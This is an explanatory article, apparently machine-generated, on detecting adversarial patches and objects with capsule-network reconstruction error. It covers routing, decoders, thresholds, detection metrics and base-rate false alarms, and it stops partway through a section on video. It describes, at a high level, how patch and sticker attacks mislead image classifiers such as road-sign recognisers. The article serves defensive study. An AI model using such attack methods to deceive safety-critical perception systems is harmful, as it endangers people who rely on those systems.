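# Detecting adversarial patches and physical objects with capsule-network reconstruction error

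## Capsule networks, adversarial patches and the detection problem

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that labels pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered to make the classifier mislabel it. Most work on defending classifiers aims to keep the label correct despite the alteration. A detector only flags the altered picture and leaves the response to another part of the system.

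One kind of detector for adversarial inputs uses the reconstruction error of a capsule network. A capsule network is a classifier whose units work in groups. Each group outputs a description of how an object or part appears in the image and a measure of how likely it is to be present. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the image from the description of the predicted class, and the detector flags the image if the reconstruction differs greatly from the original. Researchers developed this method against small changes spread over a whole image. Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, then tried it on adversarial patches, which are visible, sticker-like regions that push a classifier towards a wrong label in many different scenes.

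### A stop sign in the pipeline

Deng and colleagues use a self-driving car as their running example. A camera photographs a stop sign, a trained neural network labels the photograph "stop sign", and a decision engine brakes the car. In this simple version no later stage rechecks the photograph, so if the network labels the sign as a speed limit, the car drives on.

An attacker could compromise this chain by taking over the steering, poisoning the network's training data, or tampering with the image between camera and network. Putting a sticker on the sign requires the least privileged access, and such attacks have already worked outside the laboratory. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), which studies attacks that put a sticker in the same place on every street sign, describes an earlier attack called Robust Physical Perturbation. That attack used plain black and white stickers to make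 a road-sign classifier output a wrong label chosen by the attacker, with high success rates in both lab and field tests.

The detector runs alongside the classifier. It takes the original photograph and the classifier's internal representation of the predicted class, and outputs a yes or no. The decision engine must receive this answer before the car acts on the label.

### Capsules, poses and votes

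A unit in an ordinary neural network outputs one number, roughly the strength of some feature. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector or a matrix. This output represents how likely an entity is to be present and its pose, which describes how it appears, such as its position, size and tilt. What a pose contains depends on what the network learns. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a capsule network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then slightly changed the numbers in a digit's capsule one at a time and had the decoder redraw the digit. One number almost always controlled the digit's width. Others controlled stroke thickness, skew, or a local feature such as the size of the loop in a 6.

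Researchers developed capsule networks to address a weakness of convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images, which can recognise an object's parts while ignoring how they are arranged. Convolutional networks apply the same small feature detectors at every position, and many also use max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood and discards its exact location. In their survey *Learning with Capsules*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022) call this the Picasso problem. If the eyes, nose and mouth in a photograph of a face are shuffled, a typical network still outputs "face" because all the parts are there.

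Capsule networks compare the poses of the parts. Take a capsule *i* for a nose and a capsule *j*, one layer up, for a face. The pose of the nose carries information about any face it could belong to: a nose tilted by twenty degrees implies a face tilted by twenty degrees, and a large nose implies a large face. Training stores this part-to-whole relation in a matrix $W_{ij}$, which then stays the same for every image. Multiplying the nose's pose by the matrix gives a prediction of the face's pose, and that prediction is the nose's vote. Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018), in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, write it as

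$$V_{ij} = M_i W_{ij}$$

where $M_i$ is the pose of the lower capsule. The mouth has its own pose and its own matrix, and so its own vote for the same face. In a real face the votes nearly coincide. In a shuffled one they scatter, and since each vote consists of sixteen numbers, a close match by accident is very unlikely.

The order of multiplication matters. Suppose the head turns, and the turn multiplies every part's pose on the left by the same matrix $R$. The new vote is $R M_i W_{ij} = R V_{ij}$, so votes that agreed before the turn still agree after it, now on the pose of the turned face. This is why one set of learned matrices should work for many viewpoints.

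Routing by agreement turns votes into the next layer's output. Over a few passes for each image, it sends each lower capsule's output mainly to the higher capsule it agrees with. The detection literature uses two versions.

Dynamic routing, the 2017 version, works with vectors. The vote is the matrix times the lower capsule's vector, and the length of a capsule's output vector stands for the probability that its entity is present. To keep lengths below 1, the network passes each capsule's summed input $s$ through a squashing function,

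$$v = \frac{\|s\|^2}{1+\|s\|^2}\,\frac{s}{\|s\|}$$

which leaves the direction alone and changes only the length: an input of length 3 comes out at 0.9, one of length 0.1 at about 0.01. Each lower capsule starts by dividing its output equally among the capsules above. After each pass the procedure takes the scalar product of each vote with the higher capsule's current output and shifts weight towards the capsules where that product is large. The digit network of Sabour and colleagues has 1,152 lower capsules of eight numbers each and ten digit capsules of sixteen. With three passes it reached a test error of 0.25%, against 0.39% for a convolutional baseline with over four times as many parameters.

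EM routing, published by the same three authors a year later, gives each capsule a 4×4 pose matrix and a separate number for the probability of presence. It treats votes as points and each higher capsule as a Gaussian cluster. Expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure, then alternates between assigning votes to clusters and refitting the clusters to their votes. A higher capsule activates when its cluster is tight and has enough votes. Hinton and colleagues objected that their earlier design used vector length as a probability, which required a squashing function they could not justify on principle. Its cosine measure of agreement also saturates, so it barely separates good agreement from very good. Finally, a pose vector of 16 numbers needs 256 weights per pair of capsules, while a 4×4 matrix needs 16. On smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys from many angles, EM routing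 cut the error to 1.4%, from a previous best of 2.56%. Deng and colleagues built their capsule detectors on EM routing.

Some of the early claims for capsules have not held up well. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, trained several networks to about 99.2% accuracy on ordinary digits, then tested them on digits that had been randomly rotated, sheared, scaled and shifted. The 2017 capsule network classified 79% of the distorted digits correctly, and close to 82% with the routing removed. A capsule network with EM routing reached 93%, while a plain convolutional network that averages its features over the whole image reached 94%. These are geometric distortions and not attacks, so the results bear on the detector only indirectly. They do suggest judging the routing separately from the reconstruction. Deng and colleagues showed that the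 two are separable by also running the same detector on a modified AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with a decoder attached.

Capsules are also slow. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues cite a convolutional capsule model that used about a quarter of the arithmetic operations and a sixteenth of the parameters of its convolutional counterpart, but still ran significantly slower because current hardware and software suit the standard operations far better than voting and routing.

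### Perturbations, patches and objects

The detector's original target was the adversarial perturbation, a change bounded in size at every pixel. Given an image $x$ and a target label $\hat{y}$, the attacker looks for an altered image $\hat{x}$ that makes the target label as probable as possible while

$$\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. When ε is small, a person sees little or no difference. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, finds the direction of change that raises the classifier's error for each pixel and shifts the pixel's value by ε in that direction. The attacker computes the change for one particular image and must be able to edit that image's pixels.

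An adversarial patch is limited in area, but the pixels inside it can take any colour. The rest of the image is unchanged. The best-known example is from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the classifier output "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a small printed sticker to the table, it output "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker, a psychedelic blob, was much more effective than an ordinary picture of a toaster of the same size. They believe the attack works because a classifier must give one label to a scene with several objects, so it learns to label the most salient one, and optimisation can produce something more salient than any real object.

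Brown and colleagues cite an attack that fools a classifier on most 32×32 images by changing a single pixel, but the change must be computed separately for each image, and any wrong label counts as success. An adversarial patch must be far larger because it has to produce one chosen label on all images, wherever it is placed.

An adversarial object is a physical thing that somebody has made or altered so that a classifier mislabels it or the scene around it. Some attackers alter the target itself. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled 82 of 100 photographs as a rifle, 16 as something else incorrect and 2 as a turtle. It labelled a baseball with a pattern aimed at "espresso" as espresso in 59% of photographs. It labelled unaltered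 prints of both objects correctly every time. Other attackers place something else in the scene, as with the toaster sticker. Deng and colleagues regard this as the greater threat to an undefended system, since the attacker doesn't need to touch the target.

Deng and colleagues call all of these "patches" because an object in a photograph is a patch of pixels. That is fair as geometry, but it hides differences in how conspicuous they are, which matter for detection. The toaster sticker is garish. The turtle still looks like a turtle, because Athalye and colleagues penalised visible colour differences while optimising its surface, and in that respect it is closer to a perturbation applied to a solid object. Stickers on a stop sign fall between the two, since they alter the target but are easy to see. An argument that relies on patches being conspicuous therefore applies better to the toaster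 than to the turtle.

Both of these attacks rest on expectation over transformation, a technique from Athalye and colleagues. An ordinary perturbation tends to stop working once the camera moves or the light changes, because the attacker tuned it to one exact grid of pixels. The remedy is to put the variation into the optimisation. At each step the attacker draws a random batch of conditions, such as positions, rotations, scales, lighting and camera noise, simulates how the patch or object would look under each, and adjusts the design to raise the average probability of the target label. Brown and colleagues also averaged over background images, which is what frees a patch from any one scene. Their objective is

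$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

where $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into image $x$ at location $l$ after a rotation or rescaling $t$. The wider the range of conditions, the larger the change the attacker generally needs.

### What the attacker knows

This optimisation needs information about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network itself, including its gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only limited access, such as being able to submit images and read the labels the network returns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, treats the two separately.

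Black-box attackers, who cannot see inside the classifier, can build the attack on a different network and hope that it also works on the target. Brown and colleagues trained a patch on four networks and tested it on a fifth, with some success. Against a commercial phone app, their printed sticker worked only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. Attackers can also use trial and error. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on a patch defence, mentions a black-box attack that designs patches by reinforcement learning.

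Hinton and colleagues found their capsule network much harder to fool than a convolutional one in white-box attacks, where the attacker used each network's own gradients. When they built the adversarial images on a separate convolutional network and fed them to both, the capsule network did no better. They concluded that vanishing gradients were not the only cause of the white-box result. Still, a network that was only hard to attack through its own gradients would show much the same pattern, so the white-box result does not by itself show that capsule networks are robust to other attacks.

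Deng and colleagues assume that the attacker has white-box access but cannot access the particular car. They consider this a reasonable worst case because attacks can transfer from substitute models. They test a naive attack, which targets only the classifier, and a detector-aware attack, which tries to fool the classifier and evade the detector. The detector-aware attack is the harder test, and earlier perturbation detectors did poorly against such attacks.

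### Why detect at all

An alternative to detection is a classifier that outputs "stop sign" whatever is stuck on the sign. A detector doesn't have to recover the correct label, and in some settings flagging the attack is enough. A car that detects an attack can hand the steering to a licensed driver, who doesn't need to be an expert in spotting adversarial patches. A warning also has some value when the patch covers so much of the sign that no classifier could recover the label. However, detectors raise false alarms on clean images, and detection only helps if there is a safe fallback and time to use it.

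Deng and colleagues reasoned that because people notice patches easily, a program should detect them more easily than perturbations that people cannot see. They hypothesized that a detection method that fails against detector-aware perturbations might still work against detector-aware patches.

Building a robust detector may not be much easier than building a robust classifier, though. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. The classifier searches all images within ε/2 of a suspect image for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that image's label. If the suspect image was changed by at most ε/2, the clean original is within range, so the search can succeed. Anything it finds is within ε of the original, where a robust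 detector accepts only images with the right label. The search would take far too long to run in practice, but the proof can be used to check published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that for 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built.

The proof measures changes by distance, so it needs an adjustment to cover patches. Two images that each differ from a third by one patch can differ from each other by two, so a detector would have to withstand two patches at once to yield a classifier that withstands one. This slightly weakens the link between detection and classification, but a patch detector with near-perfect results against attackers who know about it would still deserve the same suspicion.

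## Reconstructing the image from the predicted class

If a capsule network outputs "6", its decoder draws the 6 that the winning capsule describes. For a clean 6, the drawing should be close to the input. If the input is a 9 that an attacker has altered, the drawing should look visibly different from it.

### From the label back to the pixels

The digit network of Sabour and colleagues predicts the class whose capsule has the longest vector. It then masks the other nine digit capsules by setting their numbers to zero. The decoder still receives 160 numbers, sixteen from each capsule, but only the sixteen from the predicted class's capsule can be nonzero.

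The decoder has three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. The first layer has 512 units, the second has 1,024, and the last has one for each pixel value, which makes 784 for a 28×28 greyscale digit and 3,072 for a 32×32 colour image. Units in the first two layers output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Those in the last layer map their inputs to between 0 and 1, the range in which the pixels are stored. For digits, the decoder accounts for about 1.4 million of the network's 8.2 million parameters.

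Masking also gives the decoder the predicted class, because each capsule occupies its own block of the 160 inputs and each block has its own weights into the first layer. The same sixteen numbers therefore produce different images depending on whether they come from the capsule for 3 or the capsule for 5. Sixteen numbers can't record 784 pixels exactly, so the reconstruction is always an approximation. Sabour and colleagues found that it kept many details of the digit and smoothed away noise.

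Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, write $f(x)$ for the class that the network predicts for image $x$, $v_{f(x)}$ for the pose in that class's capsule, and $r$ for the decoder. The reconstruction error is then

$$d(x) = \| r(v_{f(x)}) - x \|_2$$

The detector measures reconstruction error as the distance between the input and the reconstruction. It subtracts one from the other pixel by pixel, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Larger images give larger distances for the same average error per pixel, so distances must be divided by image size before they are compared across sizes.

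### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. The input is a 4×4 picture of a 0, with 1 for white and 0 for black. The capsule for 0 wins, and the decoder draws a slightly washed-out copy:

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&1&0\\ 1&0&0&1\\ 1&0&0&1\\ 0&1&1&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad r(v_0) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1&0.9&0.9&0.1\\ 0.9&0.1&0.1&0.9\\ 0.9&0.1&0.1&0.9\\ 0.1&0.9&0.9&0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

All sixteen pixels are off by 0.1, so the error is $\sqrt{16 \times 0.01} = 0.4$.

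Now suppose an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small to show in these rounded figures, and the capsule for 1 wins. The decoder draws a vertical stroke:

$$r(v_1) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1&0.9&0.1&0.1\\ 0.1&0.9&0.1&0.1\\ 0.1&0.9&0.1&0.1\\ 0.1&0.9&0.1&0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Eight pixels are still off by 0.1, but the other eight are off by 0.9. The error is $\sqrt{8 \times 0.01 + 8 \times 0.81} \approx 2.56$, more than six times as large, although the input has hardly changed.

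In a real attack, the perturbation itself can also add substantially to the error. On MNIST, Qin and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3, so the change over all 784 pixels can have a Euclidean length of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. A decoder that smooths away noise will not reproduce most of that change, so some of the error would remain even if the right capsule had won. A large error is therefore evidence of a problem with the image or the label, but it doesn't show which.

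### Training the decoder

The classifier and the decoder train together. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) writes the quantity that training minimises as $L = L_m + \alpha L_r$, a classification loss plus a weighted reconstruction loss. In the 2017 network the classification loss is the sum, over all ten digits, of a margin loss

$$L_k = T_k \max(0,\, 0.9 - \|v_k\|)^2 + 0.5\,(1-T_k)\max(0,\, \|v_k\| - 0.1)^2$$

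where $T_k$ is 1 if digit $k$ is in the image and 0 if it isn't. This pushes the correct capsule towards a length of at least 0.9 and every other capsule towards a length of at most 0.1. The factor 0.5 reduces the pull of the nine absent digits, which could otherwise shrink all the vectors early in training.

The reconstruction loss is the sum of squared differences between the reconstruction and the image. Sabour and colleagues multiplied it by 0.0005 so that it would not dominate the margin loss. Because the sum runs over 784 pixels, this is equivalent to a weight of about 0.39 on the mean squared error per pixel. The weight is a design choice, and *Attention routing between capsules* (2019), which describes a different capsule network with a slightly smaller decoder, uses 0.3 on the mean squared error.

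During training, masking keeps the capsule of the true class, even when another capsule is longer. If it kept the capsule of the predicted class instead, each early mistake would train the decoder to draw the wrong digit, for example a 5 from the capsule for 3. When the network is in use, it has no true label, so masking keeps the capsule of the predicted class.

Using the predicted class instead of the true one hardly matters on clean digits, because the prediction is nearly always right. It matters a great deal when an attack succeeds, for example by making the network classify a 9 as a 1. Training paired the capsule for 1 only with images of a 1, so the decoder was not trained to reconstruct a 9 from that capsule. The detector relies on this gap in the decoder's training.

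### From training aid to detector

Sabour and colleagues added the decoder as a regulariser, an extra training task meant to improve the network's performance on new images, rather than as a way to detect attacks. The decoder needs details such as the digit's slant and thickness to draw it, and the corrections that training sends back through the decoder push this information into the capsule. With three routing passes, adding the decoder cut the test error on MNIST from 0.35% to 0.25%. With a single pass, the error fell from 0.34% to 0.29%. The extra passes brought no improvement without the decoder.

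After training, the classifier no longer needs the decoder, but Sabour and colleagues used it to investigate mistakes. In one case, the network had labelled a 5 as a 3. They decoded the image from each of the two capsules and got a plausible 5 and a plausible 3, which showed how the network could confuse them. The example also shows a limit of the later detector. If an image looks like the wrong class, the reconstruction from that class's capsule can match it closely, so the detector can miss the error.

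*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) kept the decoder after training and used its reconstruction error to detect adversarial images. In one example, the decoder reconstructed a 6 and a 9 from clean images. After the researchers perturbed both images with the fast gradient sign method until the network labelled them "1", the reconstructions looked more like a 1. The decoder had learned only from clean images, so the detector needed no adversarial images for training. It also left classification unchanged and added only one pass through the decoder.

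Qin and colleagues, who included the same three researchers, checked the underlying assumption on clean MNIST digits. They reconstructed the images from the correct capsule and from the other capsules, then plotted how far each reconstruction was from the input. The correct capsule gave much lower errors, and the two distributions differed starkly. Frosst and colleagues had already published reconstructions from all ten capsules for a set of clean digits, and usually only the correct capsule produced a sensible picture.

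Reconstructions from the wrong capsules of a clean image are weaker evidence than they look, because an attack puts those capsules in a different state. In a clean image, the margin loss has pushed them close to zero length, so the decoder receives a very weak signal and will probably produce a poor reconstruction. In a successful attack, the wrong capsule is the longest of the ten, and the decoder might produce a crisp digit from it. Detection would then depend on whether that digit resembles the input.

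Frosst and colleagues also decoded attacked images from every capsule. In the examples they print, none of the reconstructions looks sensible. The reconstruction from the predicted class doesn't match the input, as the method requires, but neither does the one from the true class. The attack apparently disturbed the poses throughout the final layer as well as changing the predicted class. This helps detection, but it means that the correct label can't be recovered in these examples by decoding all ten capsules and choosing the best match, because none of them matches well.

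### Giving a convolutional network the same decoder

Class-conditional reconstruction needs a separate set of numbers for each class. Capsules provide this by design, but an ordinary convolutional network can also do so without votes or routing. Gu and colleagues use two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 160 units, which is divided into ten groups of sixteen, one for each class. The sum of a group's outputs is the score for its class. If the group for 3 has the highest score, for example, the network sets the other nine groups to zero and passes all 160 numbers to the same kind of decoder as before.

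Qin and colleagues call their version of this network CNN+CR, for "conditional reconstruction". They also built CNN+R, which skips the masking and gives the decoder the whole layer. The two networks are otherwise the same and have the same number of parameters, so any difference between them comes from the mask. Gu and colleagues also built an unmasked network, but theirs has an additional output layer that computes the class scores, so it differs from the masked one in two ways.

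Without the mask, the reconstruction error can stay low even when the label is wrong. Suppose an attacker has made the network label a 6 as a 1. In CNN+R, the other nine groups may still hold plenty of information about the 6, which the decoder can use to draw a decent 6. In CNN+CR, the decoder can use only the group for 1. In Qin and colleagues' tests of attacks that also tried to keep the error low, masking generally helped, and the capsule network did better than either convolutional network.

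The mask also affects what the units learn. Gu and colleagues repeated the 2017 test of changing one number at a time and redrawing the digit. In the unmasked network, varying most single units made little meaningful difference, even between −8 and 8. In the masked network, changing single units altered recognisable properties of the digit. Their explanation is that the mask keeps the features of different classes from becoming entangled. The groups of units in a masked convolutional network therefore work somewhat like poses, though the capsule network responded to far smaller changes, between −0.2 and 0.2.

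The mask seems to matter less for training than for detection, where it ties the reconstruction to the predicted class. When Gu and colleagues trained capsule networks to recognise pairs of overlapping digits, accuracy was 90.2% with no decoder, 93.3% with a masked decoder and 93.2% with an unmasked one. The benefit came from having to reconstruct the image, with or without the mask.

### Autoencoders that ignore the label

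Reconstruction error was already in use as an attack detector before anyone tried it with capsules. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trained a separate network called an autoencoder, which encodes an image in an internal representation and then tries to reproduce the image from it. They trained it on clean images only and measured

$$E(x) = \| x - ae(x) \|_p$$

where $ae(x)$ is the autoencoder's copy and $p$ selects the way of measuring distance. They found it sufficient to use two such detectors, one with $p=1$ and one with $p=2$. The reasoning is that natural images make up a very small part of all possible pixel combinations, and that adversarial images mostly lie outside it. An autoencoder that has learned from natural images should copy others badly. This has a practical advantage over the capsule method, since MagNet can protect an existing classifier without any change to it.

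MagNet's autoencoder never receives the classifier's label. Its error shows whether the image resembles the training images in general, and a 9 resembles them whether the classifier outputs "9" or "1". If the attacker's changes are small enough for the autoencoder to copy the image closely, the error stays low. Meng and Chen added another detector to address this problem. It runs the classifier on both the image and the autoencoder's copy, and rejects the image if the two sets of class probabilities differ sharply. This detector does use the classifier's output, but it doesn't reconstruct the image from the predicted class.

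The two methods also differ in how much information the decoder gets. One of the autoencoders that Meng and Chen used on MNIST never reduces the image's resolution, so it can pass fine detail through. A capsule decoder gets only sixteen numbers, so it reproduces clean images less exactly but is also less able to copy an attacker's changes.

Qin and colleagues justify conditioning on the class by citing arguments that adversarial images can lie within the distribution of natural images. If so, a detector that only checks whether an image looks natural will miss some of them. MagNet's record partly supports this concern. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites evidence that MagNet was less effective against attacks that keep the sum of the absolute pixel changes small, even when the attacker didn't know MagNet was in use. Meng and Chen themselves reported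 that its performance fell sharply once the attacker knew its parameters.

An attacker who has the autoencoder can compute how each pixel affects its output and adjust the image accordingly. The same is true of a capsule network's decoder, so this weakness has little to do with the autoencoder ignoring the label. Conditioning on the class makes the attack harder, because the image must now match a reconstruction of the wrong class, but the attacker can still compute each pixel's effect.

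### Drawing first and classifying afterwards

Analysis by synthesis reconstructs the image first and then classifies it. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued that defences like MagNet fail because many adversarial images look normal and the classifier behind the defence is just as vulnerable as before. They therefore replaced the separate classifier with ten variational autoencoders, one trained for each digit. A variational autoencoder is an autoencoder that also learns which internal descriptions are typical, so it can generate new images. Each one describes its digit with eight numbers, $z$.

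To classify an image, their system looks for the best possible drawing of it as a 0, then as a 1, and so on. For each class $c$ it computes

$$\ell_c^*(x) = \max_z \left[ -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_c(z) - x\|_2^2 - D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(z,\sigma\mathbb{1})\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,\mathbb{1})\big) \right] + C$$

where $G_c(z)$ is the drawing and $\sigma$ and $C$ are constants. The first term is a squared reconstruction error. The second penalises descriptions that would be unusual for the class. Apart from some rescaling, the class with the highest score becomes the label. Here the reconstruction error decides the label, while in the capsule method it checks a label that the network has already chosen.

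The search takes a lot of computation. For each class, the system tries 8,000 random values of $z$ and then improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. For ten digits, it compares the image with 80,000 candidates and takes 500 gradient steps. An encoder could produce a value of $z$ in a single pass, and Schott and colleagues used encoders during training, but they dropped them for classification because an encoder is a neural network that an attacker can fool.

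The capsule detector accepts this risk. Its pose comes from a single pass through a network that the attacker may be manipulating, so a poor reconstruction can mean that the class is wrong or only that the pose is wrong. The search also gives analysis by synthesis a robustness guarantee. A small change to the image can change its distance from any fixed reconstruction only slightly, so the scores also change only slightly. Schott and colleagues used this to calculate, for each MNIST test image, a distance within which no perturbation could change the label. It averaged 0.69 in Euclidean length, assuming the search finds the best $z$. The capsule method lacks this guarantee because a small change to the input can produce a large change in the pose, and therefore in the reconstruction.

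In return, the capsule method offers speed and an accurate classifier. Analysis by synthesis reached 99% accuracy on MNIST but only 54% in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Qin and colleagues' capsule network reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10, since its classification accuracy doesn't depend on how well a photograph can be reconstructed. The detector's accuracy still depends on the reconstruction, however, and Qin and colleagues concede that where a photograph contains several objects, it "seems misguided" to reconstruct all of it from the pose of one class.

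## Turning reconstruction error into an alarm

The decoder gives every image a reconstruction error, but a car's decision engine needs a yes or no. The detector compares the error with a fixed threshold $\theta$ and flags the image if

$$d(x) > \theta$$

Frosst and colleagues proposed a method for choosing $\theta$ that later studies kept. They ran the trained network on clean validation images held back from training and set $\theta$ at the 95th percentile of the errors. With 1,000 validation images, $\theta$ is the 950th smallest error. Fifty clean images have larger errors, so the false-positive rate on this set is 5% by construction. Deng and colleagues used the same percentile but divided each error by the image's height times its width and took the percentile from test images.

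### Setting the threshold without attacks

This rule needs only clean images to set the threshold $\theta$, so it isn't tuned to a particular attack that a new one might replace. But it fixes only the false-positive rate. It could flag 99% of attacks or 9%, and the designer has to run attacks to find out. The choice of 5% is also arbitrary. Frosst and colleagues, and later Qin and colleagues, noted that the best threshold depends on how likely an attack is, but neither group tuned it.

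Whether the 5% false-alarm rate holds for new images depends on where those images come from. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a general form of the same rule. They score how strange each image in a calibration set is, then give each new image a p-value, the share of calibration images that score at least as high. Raising an alarm at p < 0.05 flags images that score in the top 5%. If the new image and the calibration images are independent draws from the same source, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound also holds under a weaker condition called exchangeability, which requires only that every ordering of the images is equally likely.

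The calibration images must be new to the network, because training lowers the error on the training images and a threshold taken from them would be too low. The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all clean images. If a decoder reconstructs 1s better than 8s, clean 8s will set off false alarms more often than clean 1s.

A much lower false-positive rate, such as 1 in 10,000, needs a very large calibration set if the threshold is a simple percentile. SelfOracle, the system in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019), uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error to predict when a simulated self-driving car is about to crash or leave the road. Instead of a percentile, it fits a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving and takes the threshold from the distribution's upper tail. In the paper's example, the average error works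 out at about 0.038 and the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate at about 0.065. This method can give a threshold for any rate, but at very low rates it relies on the fitted curve where there is hardly any data.

### Measuring performance on attacked images

The detection rate is the share of all attacked images that the detector flags. The fooling rate is the share that fool the classifier, whether or not the detector flags them. The undetected success rate is the share that fool the classifier without being flagged.

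One of Deng and colleagues' results shows how these fit together. In a detector-aware patch attack on a capsule network for CIFAR-10, the detection rate was 25.3%, the fooling rate 36.5% and the undetected success rate 29.4%. For 100 attacked images, with some rounding, that gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier fooled | 7 | 29 | 36 |
| Classifier not fooled | 18 | 46 | 64 |
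| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The detector's 25% detection rate includes alarms for patches that had failed anyway. These made up 18 of its 25 alarms, and it flagged only 7 of the 36 patches that worked. If all 25 alarms had been for successful attacks, the detection rate would have been the same, but only 11 of the 36 would have got through.

Qin and colleagues made this objection to the detection rate, on the grounds that a detector doesn't have to catch attacks that fail. They reported the undetected success rate instead, which for an attack with target label $t_i$ on image $i$ is

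$$R_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x'_i) = t_i \ \text{and}\ d(x'_i) \le \theta\big]$$

where $x'_i$ is the attacked image. This is the number that matters most for the system as a whole, but it mixes the classifier's performance with the detector's. An undetected success rate of 2% could mean that every attack fooled the classifier and the detector caught 98% of them. It could also mean that only 2% fooled the classifier and the detector caught none.

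Dividing the undetected success rate by the fooling rate separates the two and gives the miss rate among successful attacks. In the CIFAR-10 example, this is 29.4/36.5, or 81%. A detector that flagged 5% of images at random would have a miss rate of 95%, so 81% is only a little better than chance. Frosst and colleagues had already plotted the share of successful attacks that the detector caught, which is one minus the miss rate, next to the overall detection rate.

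The miss rate is unreliable when few attacks succeed. If only four succeed, each one accounts for 25 percentage points. The miss rate also excludes detections of failed attacks, even though the operator can still learn from them that someone placed a patch.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a system processes a million images, 100 of which attackers have altered, and its detector has a detection rate of 25% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 25 of the altered images and 49,995 of the 999,900 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 2,000 is real.

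Bayes' theorem gives the general formula. If $\pi$ is the share of images that are attacked, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi) F}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, most alarms are false unless $F$ is tiny too. Even a detector that caught all 100 attacks would produce about 500 false alarms for each real one. If it caught only 25% of attacks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 40,000 for half the alarms to be real. The absence of an alarm also means little here, because 99.99% of the images were clean to begin with.

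In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. He imagined an installation that logs a million records a day, twenty of them left by intruders. Even if the software detected every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. He expected security staff to learn quickly to ignore such a system, which intruders can exploit. He mentions that people in the security trade had long known that the time to get past ordinary electronic alarms is during the day, when staff are used to false alarms.

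Computer security still lacks a clear understanding of what counts as a low false-alarm rate, according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022). *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) repeats Axelsson's point that even a 1% rate means thousands of false alarms a day at realistic volumes. By that standard, the 5% rate used in the capsule studies to compare detectors in the laboratory is far too high for most real uses.

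The rate of 100 attacks in a million images is only an illustration, and a smaller share of alarms would be false if attacks were common. If attackers had altered one image in ten, the same detector would raise 25,000 true alarms and 45,000 false ones, which a team of reviewers might find useful. At the original rate, only about one alarm in 2,000 is real, so the detector is worth having only if the benefit of stopping one attack outweighs the harm of about 2,000 false alarms. That could be true if each alarm makes a car slow down briefly, but hardly if it triggers an emergency stop.

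Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and detections. Stocco and colleagues set SelfOracle's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate and then for 1%. With one type of autoencoder and one driving network, the measured false-alarm rate in normal conditions fell from 4.2% to 0.3%, and the share of crashes and road departures that SelfOracle predicted fell from 76% to 55%. At stricter settings, both rates approached zero, which made the system useless.

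### Video and repeated alarms

At 30 frames a second, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate produces an average of 1.5 false alarms a second, or 5,400 an hour. If the frames were independent, requiring several alarms in a row would be a simple fix. Three false alarms in a row would have a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so they would happen about once every four and a half minutes. Five in a row would happen about once every 30 hours.

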